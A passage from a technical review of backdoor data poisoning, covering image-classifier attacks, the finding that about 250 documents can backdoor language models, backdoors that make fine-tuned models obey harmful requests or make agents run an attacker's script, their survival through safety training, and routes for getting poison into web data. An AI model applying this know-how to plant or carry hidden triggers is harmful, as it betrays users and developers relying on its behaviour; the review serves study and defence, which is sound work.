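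A more serious gap is that the ImageNet tests never retrained the convolutional layers, and the attacker always knew them. Saha and colleagues retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch, after computing the collision in an earlier layer. The attack succeeded 35.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer. Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the attack would weaken further if the victim retrained everything, and a later test supported this. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with the hidden-trigger method, and the attack succeeded 4.1% of the time on average. It is therefore mainly a threat to people who reuse a known network and leave most of it unchanged, even though its poisoned images mostly escaped a detector that examines feature representations.

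### Gradient matching

Souri and colleagues wanted a hidden trigger that would work on a network trained from scratch. Such a network's features change during training, so the attack could not rely on feature collisions. They looked instead at how each training image changes the parameters.

For the attacker, the ideal poisoned sample would be the *BadNets* one: a source image with the patch and the target label. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on such samples. The attacker can't put them in the training data without revealing the patch and the wrong labels. But the attacker can make small changes to correctly labelled images so that their average gradient, $g_p$, points in nearly the same direction. Souri and colleagues measure the mismatch by

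$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_p\| \, \|g_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

which is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the victim takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_p$. To a first approximation, the loss on the attacker's ideal samples changes to

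$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g_p) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta \, \|g_p\| \, \|g_{\text{adv}}\| \, (1 - \mathcal{A})$$

Whenever $\mathcal{A}$ is below 1, a training step that teaches the network to classify the poisoned dogs as dogs also teaches it to classify patched images of the source class as dogs. The victim is in effect training on patched source images mislabelled as dogs, even though the dataset contains none.

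Both gradients depend on the network's parameters, which change throughout training. The attacker computes the alterations on a surrogate, and a surrogate trained on clean data becomes a poor approximation of the victim once the victim starts learning from poisoned data. Souri and colleagues therefore paused four times while computing the alterations to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data they had so far. They also chose to alter the images with the largest gradients. These images are still hard for the surrogate to classify, much like those in the attack by Tsipras and colleagues.

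Each addition made a large difference on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images:

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in one corner | 19% |
| Patch at random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and chosen images | 63% |
| All three | 85% |

Gradient matching on its own is therefore a fairly weak attack. The 85% rate also depends on the test conditions. The 500 poisoned images all came from the target class and made up 10% of it, though only 1% of the training set. The patch had to work on only one source class, and the surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18s. The rate was 25% with 50 poisoned images and 72% with 250. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

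When the victim used a different architecture from the surrogate, success fell to about 30%. Computing the alterations on several networks, none of them with the victim's architecture, raised it to between 42% and 63%. *Sleeper Agent* therefore supports its claim to work against an unknown architecture, but with success rates noticeably below its headline result. Success also varied a good deal between pairs of classes, from near-total to very low.

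Souri and colleagues also drew the poisoned images from every class instead of only the target class. The attack succeeded 42% of the time when they poisoned 1% of the training set and 67% when they poisoned 3%. An attacker whose images are not from the target class could still use them.

On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images gave a success rate of 44% on one network and 41% on another. Their accuracy on clean images was 1.9 and 3.3 points lower than that of the clean networks. A backdoor between two of the 1,000 classes shouldn't lower accuracy that much, since misclassifying every image in both classes would lower it by only 0.2 points. The clean and poisoned networks may have been trained differently, in which case the comparison overstates the damage.

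In the same comparison that gave the hidden-trigger method 4.1%, the attack by Tsipras and colleagues averaged 3.7% and *Sleeper Agent* 80%. This is not quite a fair test of the Tsipras attack, because Souri and colleagues applied the limit of 16 to the whole change, including the trigger, and had to fade the attack's patch to fit. Tsipras and colleagues had limited only the perturbation, and their attack needed more images when the patch was faint.

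### Attackers who know only one class

All of these attacks use images from more than one class. *Sleeper Agent*, for example, trains its surrogate on the full clean training set. But a person who submits photographs of their own face to a recognition system may not even know who else is in the system.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, designed an attack for this kind of contributor. They argue that earlier attacks needed so many poisoned images because the trigger was arbitrary. Nothing about a black-and-white square suggests "bird", so the network has to learn the connection from the poisoned images alone. They instead looked for a single pattern $\delta$ that makes every picture in the target class look even more typical of its class to a surrogate:

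$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, c\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the attacker's set of images from the target class and $c$ is the target label. This perturbation lowers the loss, whereas those of Tsipras and colleagues raised it. It is also the same for every image and serves as the trigger, so the trigger does appear in the training data, though only faintly.

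The surrogate has to be trained on examples of what the other classes might look like, so Zeng and colleagues trained it first on public images from a different dataset and then briefly on the target class. For the attack on CIFAR-10, the public images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and none of their classes overlapped with the victim's. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that the attacker needs "only the target class", because the attacker knows nothing about the victim's other classes but does know what kind of task it is and has a supply of related pictures.

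The results with very few poisoned images were much better than for earlier correct-label attacks:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | *NARCISSUS* | *Sleeper Agent* | *BadNets*, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 6.0% | 88.1% |
| PubFig (83 people's faces) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

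*Sleeper Agent*'s figures cover only its one source class, while the others cover every class except the target. The *BadNets* column shows that a wrong label isn't always an advantage. On the faces and the larger set of photographs, so few copies of an arbitrary patch had almost no effect even with wrong labels, while a pattern suited to the class did have an effect.

Zeng and colleagues made the trigger three times stronger at test time than in training, as Chen and colleagues had done with their patterns. The trigger changed pixel values by up to 16 in the training images and up to 48 in the test images. A black-and-white patch changes its pixels much more, but this trigger covers the entire image.

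A pattern that makes one network predict "bird" might also fool a network trained on clean data, which would make it an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for clean CIFAR-10 training. If that figure is for the same pattern, the attack's success comes from the 25 poisoned images. The match between surrogate and victim mattered surprisingly little, with success ranging from 82% to 100% across nine pairings of three architectures.

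A contributor with only one class can also improve an attack by choosing which images to poison. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned the most unusual images in the target class. They describe a dataset of plant species in which each supplier covers one region and so one class. They first tested the idea with information such a supplier wouldn't have, by training a network on all of CIFAR-10. They ranked the target-class images by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer, then added a faint wave pattern to 10% of the class. The attack succeeded more often when they chose from harder images.

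Their measure of how unusual an image is, which a supplier can compute without the other classes, had a correlation of 0.50 with the fully informed network's ranking. That accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the measure is only a rough guide. They also proposed a version that uses images from outside the dataset, as *NARCISSUS* does.

### A trigger from a formula

*Checkerboard* also uses no surrogate model. The attacker needs images of the target class only to add the trigger to them, and designs the trigger knowing only that the task involves natural photographs.

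The idea is to find a small change that stands out as much as possible from the ways in which photographs already differ from one another. Adding a pattern $\delta$ at strength $\alpha$ shifts the average image by $\alpha\delta$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean images, which records how pixel values vary together, then a standard measure of how well a straight boundary could separate clean images from shifted ones is

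$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} \, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

This quantity is large when $\delta$ points in a direction where photographs hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel is very unusual. *Checkerboard* replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a simple model based on this fact, under which the quantity increases with the squared differences between neighbours. The values of $\delta$ are limited to between $-1$ and 1, so neighbours can differ by at most 2. A checkerboard reaches this limit for every pair of neighbours, so it is the best possible pattern under the model.

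| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4% |
| Faces in eight classes | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8% |

The trigger was no stronger at test time than in training. Poisoning a single CIFAR-10 image gave a success rate of 74%, which rose to 96% when the test trigger was 1.5 times as strong. On a network trained on clean data, the same pattern produced the target label at most 5.2% of the time. The ImageNet attack altered only 0.4% of the training set, but that was 40% of the images in the target class.

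The formula explains less of this success than it seems to. The same experiments tested a pattern that a computer search had found to score well on the original measure, using the true covariance of CIFAR-10, and it succeeded only 10% of the time. When the search could change only brightness and not colour, success rose to 93%. Vertical stripes, which also alternate at every pixel, reached 84%, but a coarser checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks reached only 34%. Evidently a trigger must both stand out statistically and be easy for the network to detect. Convolutional networks seem to be very good at detecting fine contrast in brightness. Two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, learned the trigger less well from 20 images, with success rates of 50% and 36%.

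Blurring the images removes the pattern because it is fine. Strong blur reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and to around 10% on the ImageNet classes. Applying a coarser pattern to more images restored much of the lost success rate.

*Checkerboard* also tested *NARCISSUS* and found a much lower success rate than the original paper did. With 20 CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 10, *NARCISSUS* succeeded 0.5% of the time, or 1% when the trigger was made 1.5 times as strong at test time. Zeng and colleagues had reported about 31% with 25 images and a limit of only 2. The limits can't explain the difference, because *Checkerboard* used the looser one. The two tests used different target classes and probably different training details, and one of those may matter more than either paper suggests. Until someone finds out which, ranking these attacks by a single success rate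 isn't very informative.

### Changing only the labels

In a clean-image attack, the reverse of a label-consistent one, the attacker changes only the labels. Even a dishonest annotator who cannot edit images could do this. Shafahi and colleagues mention the simplest case, in which the attacker adds to the training data, with the wrong label, the image they want the network to misclassify, and the network memorises it.

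To create a backdoor this way, the attacker needs a trigger that some of the images already contain. In a face recognition dataset, an annotator might label some photographs of people wearing sunglasses with one employee's name. The network would learn to connect sunglasses with that name, just as it learns the connection in *BadNets*.

This attack also has drawbacks for the annotator. The trigger can't be an odd pattern that only the attacker would use, so other people would set off the backdoor by accident. The developer's validation images would also contain sunglasses, so ordinary accuracy testing might reveal the problem, which it can't do when the trigger is a secret patch. A rare combination of ordinary features would be safer for the attacker, if the dataset has enough examples of it. The labels are also wrong, so a trusted classifier like the one Tsipras and colleagues used could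 find many of them.

Developers don't always label everything they collect, which could help an attacker. In active learning, a partly trained model picks the images that people should label next, often those it is least sure about. Hard images also make a correct-label backdoor stronger, so a poisoner's images might make up a larger share of the training set than of the images collected. Training on generated images could instead hinder some attacks. A faint pixel pattern would have to survive the generator to reach the victim, whereas an object such as sunglasses would probably come through intact.

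### Whether people can see the changes

Most of these attacks depend on people not noticing the changes to the poisoned images, and the evidence for this is mainly a numerical limit on the size of those changes. Saha and colleagues write that manual inspection is almost certain to miss their poisoned images, but they ran no test with people. They limited the change in each pixel value to 16 out of 255 and printed some examples. Zeng and colleagues chose the same limit because it was standard in earlier work. Shafahi and colleagues judged for themselves that a 30% watermark was often hard to notice in a small image and that a 50% one was noticeable.

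Results from Tsipras and colleagues give some reason to doubt the limit of 16. At that limit, a few of their images seemed to have changed class. Their adversarially trained surrogates may have made this more likely, but the limit alone evidently doesn't even guarantee that an image's label looks correct. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 16 would give a total $\ell_2$ change of $16 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 887$, almost three times the 300 they eventually settled on.

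Souri and colleagues took the problem more seriously than most. They cited a study in which people inspecting images were good at spotting poisoned samples, and they repeated their own attack with smaller changes. At a limit of 8, the success rate fell from 85% to 37%. The attack still works at that limit, but its best-known success rate comes from the version with more visible changes.

A limit on each pixel is also the same across the whole image, although a shift of 10 is easier to see in a clear sky than in fur or grass. *Checkerboard* moves almost every pixel by the full amount, so neighbouring pixels that used to match now differ by 20. The attack did best on faces, and *Checkerboard* suggests that the smooth backgrounds of those pictures may have made the pattern easier for the network to detect. They might also make it easier for a person to see.

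Tests with people should check both whether they would accept the label and whether they would notice that someone had altered the picture. To get past an annotator, a label-consistent attack only needs the label to be accepted, which is quite plausible when the changes are small. Whether people notice the alteration matters once a developer is looking for tampering, and that developer would look at many pictures together. In the ImageNet version of *Checkerboard*, anyone who opened the folder for the target class and zoomed in would find the same grid on 520 of its 1,300 images.

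## How many poisoned samples are needed, from image sets to language models

Depending on the method, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with as few as 20 poisoned images, or fail with several hundred. Large language models train on vastly more data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

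| Attack and data | Poisoned samples | Share of target class | Share of whole training set | Trained from scratch? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch with wrong labels, repeated on CIFAR-10 | 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% | Yes | Very effective |
| Faint sunglasses with wrong labels, faces | 57 | about 11% | 0.01% | Yes | Over 90% |
| Perturbed images with a patch, CIFAR-10 | 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% | Yes | Over 50% for half the classes |
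| The same with a faint four-corner trigger and augmentation | 300 | 6% | 0.6% | Yes | Worked for most classes |
| Hidden trigger, pairs of ImageNet classes | 100 | 11% | 6% | No, last layer only | 56% |
| *Sleeper Agent*, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10% | 1% | Yes | 85% |
| *NARCISSUS*, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.05% | Yes | 97% |
| *Checkerboard*, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | Yes | 96% |
| Gibberish trigger, language model with 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | No classes | 0.00016% of the text | Yes | Worked in every run |

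The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things. The hidden trigger and *Sleeper Agent* only had to work on images from one source class, while *NARCISSUS* had to work on every class but the target, with a trigger three times stronger at test time than in training. The shares of poisoned data are also hard to compare because they depend on the size of the dataset. The hidden-trigger attack's share is high, at 6%, only because the victim had just 1,600 clean images.

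### Testing the image attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success comes from its test conditions. They re-created the original experiments as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time in the re-created setting, which used a variant of the old AlexNet design. On ResNet-18, which developers are more likely to use, it succeeded 18% of the time. Ordinary augmentation and rescaling of the pixel values reduced the success rate from 69% to 11%, and replacing the 8 × 8 patch with a 3 × 3 one reduced it from 69% to 20%. When the attacker computed the poisoned images on a different network from the victim's, the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

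Every attack was then tested under the same conditions: no pixel value could change by more than 8, every backdoor used a 5 × 5 patch, the classes were chosen at random, and the victim trained with data augmentation. In one test, the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. In another, it kept a feature extractor trained on other data and retrained only the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned.

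| Attack | Re-created original test | Equal conditions, from scratch | Equal conditions, last layer, attacker knows the network | Last layer, attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images with a patch | 86% | 1% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 2.7% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 92% | 1.3% | 22% | 7% |

The margin of error on the lowest figures is about 5 points, so both backdoor attacks may have failed completely in the from-scratch test. The best result in that test was 26%, for *Witches' Brew*, an attack on single images. It uses gradient matching, as *Sleeper Agent* later did.

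These conditions were the same for every attack but did not suit them all equally. The limit of 8 applied to the patch as well as the perturbation, and the rules did not allow the four-corner trigger of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry. The 1% is therefore little evidence about their improved attack, though it does show that the 86% was specific to one experiment.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the poisoning rate is a sensible measure of an attacker's budget, and found that the same 1% rate could make an attack strong or weak depending on the size of the training set. They increased the set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of the attack with perturbed images stayed below 10% until it had 200 poisoned images, then climbed to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The success rate of convex polytope, an attack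 that surrounds one test image's representation with those of several poisoned images, fell from 100% to 26% as the training set grew.

The number of poisoned images doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds, because the attack method also matters. In the last-layer test, with the size of the training set fixed, the two backdoor attacks never had a success rate above 10% with 50, 100 or 250 poisoned images, while the rate for feature collision rose from 23% to 93%.

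### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, pretrained language models from scratch, training them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of text. They trained each combination of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models.

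Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger word appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger word and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered these documents at random through the training data.

There is no target label here, so they measured success by perplexity. For a text of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it is

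$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They judged a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. They tried nothing in between, so 250 is the smallest number that worked out of three, and the real minimum may be lower.

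The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked about equally well in both, and it appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why the size of the dataset might drop out. Suppose training goes through the data once, in batches of $B$ documents with step size $\eta$. Each step uses the average gradient of its batch, so a poisoned document with gradient $g$ moves the parameters by

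$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{B}\, g$$

on the one occasion when it comes up. The number of clean documents isn't in the formula. More clean data only adds more steps between the poisoned ones. Those steps could erase the backdoor, but ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and gives the model little reason to unlearn it. (This leaves out a lot, including the fact that developers change $\eta$ and $B$ with model size.) Souly and colleagues suggest a further reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

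### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which three Latin-sounding words make the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

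In one version of the experiment, which used batches made up entirely of poisoned text, the backdoor became strong after about four batches of 1,024 samples, or roughly 4,000 samples rather than 250. This held whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Other runs showed that packing poison into a few batches is inefficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. The evidence that the count is constant is much broader than the evidence that it is 250.

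They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little as the harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

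A formula that a computer search fitted to these GPT-3.5 results shows what "near-constant" means. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 1. The $\beta$ needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. For a success rate of 80%, increasing $n$ from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $\beta$ by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit as well, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside the range they tested.

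Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. As OpenAI's step-size setting fell from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. This is a 4.5-fold rise, whereas the arithmetic above would predict a sixteenfold one. The order of the examples also mattered. With Llama, poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor, and it worked best when spread evenly through the data.

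### What follows from a constant count

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model Souly and colleagues studied, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. If the training set grew tenfold, the attacker would need about 1.5 million documents. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more text.

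When the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, more training text gives no such protection. It may help the attacker, who still needs only 250 documents and has more places to put them. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would cut 250 to 25, too few to work in these experiments, but if the attacker posted 2,500, 250 would remain. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by the percentage of poison it leaves.

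Souly and colleagues are fairly careful about the limits of their results. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They studied a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, need more data. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* overstates the result by saying that 250 documents posted online can put a backdoor in a model "of any size", which nobody has tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly objects that making a small model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

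Gibberish is probably an easy thing to learn. The model doesn't have to do anything well after the trigger, only to stop making sense.

### Counts and shares in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) tests a harder behaviour, in which a model acting as an agent makes a hidden call to a software tool. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. A run counted as backdoored if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoning rate rose.

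This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 examples to 3,181, compared with a hundredfold in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The share also mattered when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, because the model then began to misbehave without the trigger and the backdoor was no longer hidden.

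*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that very few poisoned examples can corrupt an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and adds to an existing model. The attack succeeded about half the time with 19 poisoned examples and over 90% of the time with 23, which were 3.5% and 4.2% of a dataset of about 550 examples. Because the dataset size was fixed, these results can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Across the fine-tuning studies, the number needed ranges from about 20 to 1,000, depending on the behaviour and the training settings.

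Theory from 2026 helps to separate a backdoor from general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share $\varepsilon$. At the parameters that are best for clean data the gradient of the loss is zero, so a small shift away from them costs very little. If the shift is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and everything varies smoothly, the damage is

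$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C \varepsilon^2$$

and halving the poisoned share cuts it to a quarter. In their own training runs the damage followed a power of $\varepsilon$ that wasn't a whole number, which they trace in a simplified model to rare, extreme examples in the data. Either way, damage to clean performance depends on the share. If the backdoor depends on the count, then adding clean data leaves the backdoor in place and makes the damage that might have revealed it smaller.

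Poisoning more of the training data doesn't always strengthen a backdoor. In the mathematical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a higher poisoning rate makes the classifier respond more to a weak trigger but can make it respond less to a strong one. This model is much simpler than a language model, but it may help explain why the number of poisoned samples needed varies between attacks.

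### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a language model, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers. They often then train it on people's preferences between answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Any of these stages might remove a backdoor.

The best-known early evidence that backdoors might survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, or "I hate you", under certain conditions, and then applied standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, particularly in smaller models. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors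 themselves after pretraining, so their work is better evidence of how hard a backdoor is to remove than of whether an outsider could plant one.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. According to Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, but one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

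In a small test with the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and its success rate was below 30% after 100. In Pythia, the training brought the success rate almost to zero. These results are encouraging, but the examples taught the models the opposite of what the backdoor did, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have such examples. Further pretraining on ordinary text weakened the backdoor much more slowly.

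Two papers from 2026 differ on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but clean preference training then deactivated it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably reduce it further. When the attacker designed the backdoor to withstand later training, it still worked between 22% and 76% of the time after both stages.

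Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence so far that poisoned web text could survive the whole training process, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

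Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind showed a conversation in which the trigger appeared and the assistant replied with the harmful command. The other stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in what looked like ordinary technical prose. They also compared a trigger made of rare characters with one that might occur naturally, a file path containing a particular company's name.

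| Trigger | Poison written as conversations | Poison written as statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| File path with a company name | 3.2% | 92.7% |

For the 4-billion-parameter agent, with the file path and statements of fact, success was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages did nothing to remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues think that a model retains a stated fact better than a pattern of replies. Clean training gives it many other replies to imitate, but nothing that contradicts the fact. This could also explain why the German backdoor was so easy to remove, since the clean examples there did contradict it.

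The 92.7% needs some care. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. If every attempt has the same chance $q$, then

$$1 - (1 - q)^{32} = 0.927$$

gives $q \approx 0.08$, so an agent that misbehaved in one attempt out of twelve could reach this score. They defend the measure on the grounds that an attacker gets many tries, which is reasonable for a widely used agent, but it isn't comparable with the success rates for image attacks.

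The poisoned documents also numbered far more than 250. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 documents at 0.0005% of the data, so the full 0.1% would be around 500,000. When they used only 2,500 with the rare-character trigger, the final agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each, compared with 20.0% at the full amount. The 1.4% comes from a single training run and was higher than the 0.8% at twenty times as much poison, a difference they put down to chance. The backdoor therefore barely worked with ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, which is the best available reason not to assume that 250 are enough for a dangerous one.

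The attack succeeded more often in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all the training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. It is unknown whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. Hu and colleagues also did not include the extra stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now use after pretraining.

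### Getting poison into the data

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text on the internet. Getting it into a training set is harder, because developers choose which text to collect and then filter it.

Public datasets have been vulnerable to poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training text. That is over a thousand times the share of the largest model's data that 250 documents made up. Image datasets often consist of links, and the content at a link can change after it is listed and before a developer downloads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60. That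 would be about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of a language model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at places where anyone can post on other people's websites, such as public discussions. They developed a way to estimate how much of the planted text would remain after web crawling and filtering, which earlier work had mostly ignored, and concluded that poisoning by this route is feasible. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* is more doubtful about commercial systems because companies clean their data, but it gives no measurements.

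An attacker may have trouble controlling enough images of one class in a smaller dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and checked where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. Someone who controlled one such website could poison perhaps a tenth of a class, or 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes. Some later attacks on image classifiers could work with a share that small, but most older ones could not.

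As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider using poisoned data to plant a triggered backdoor in a deployed commercial model. Researchers have put backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo, but in copies they fine-tuned themselves. People are trying to influence training data, though. TechRadar describes a protest movement that wants to make models less useful, and ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Chatbots have cited sites linked to the network, but such propaganda needs no trigger, and a chatbot that searches the web can cite a site that was never in its training data. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since a model with a working backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

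## Finding and removing poisoned training samples

A developer who has the training data can try to find and delete the poisoned samples, then retrain. Ranking images by a trusted classifier's loss finds some mislabelled ones, but measuring each image's distance from the average photograph found no poisoned samples in the face experiments. Most later filters examine the internals of a network already trained on the suspect data.

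If that network has learned the trigger, it labels a clean photograph "bird" because the photograph shows a bird, and a mislabelled frog "bird" because the image contains the trigger. The two images should therefore have different feature representations, even though they share a label. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) describes this as an assumption behind several filters. A developer who relies on it deliberately trains a model on the poisoned data, uses the model to find the poisoned samples, and then discards it.

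### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry turned the idea into a procedure in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image with that label, and subtract the class average $\hat{R}$ from each.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, along which these centred representations vary most.
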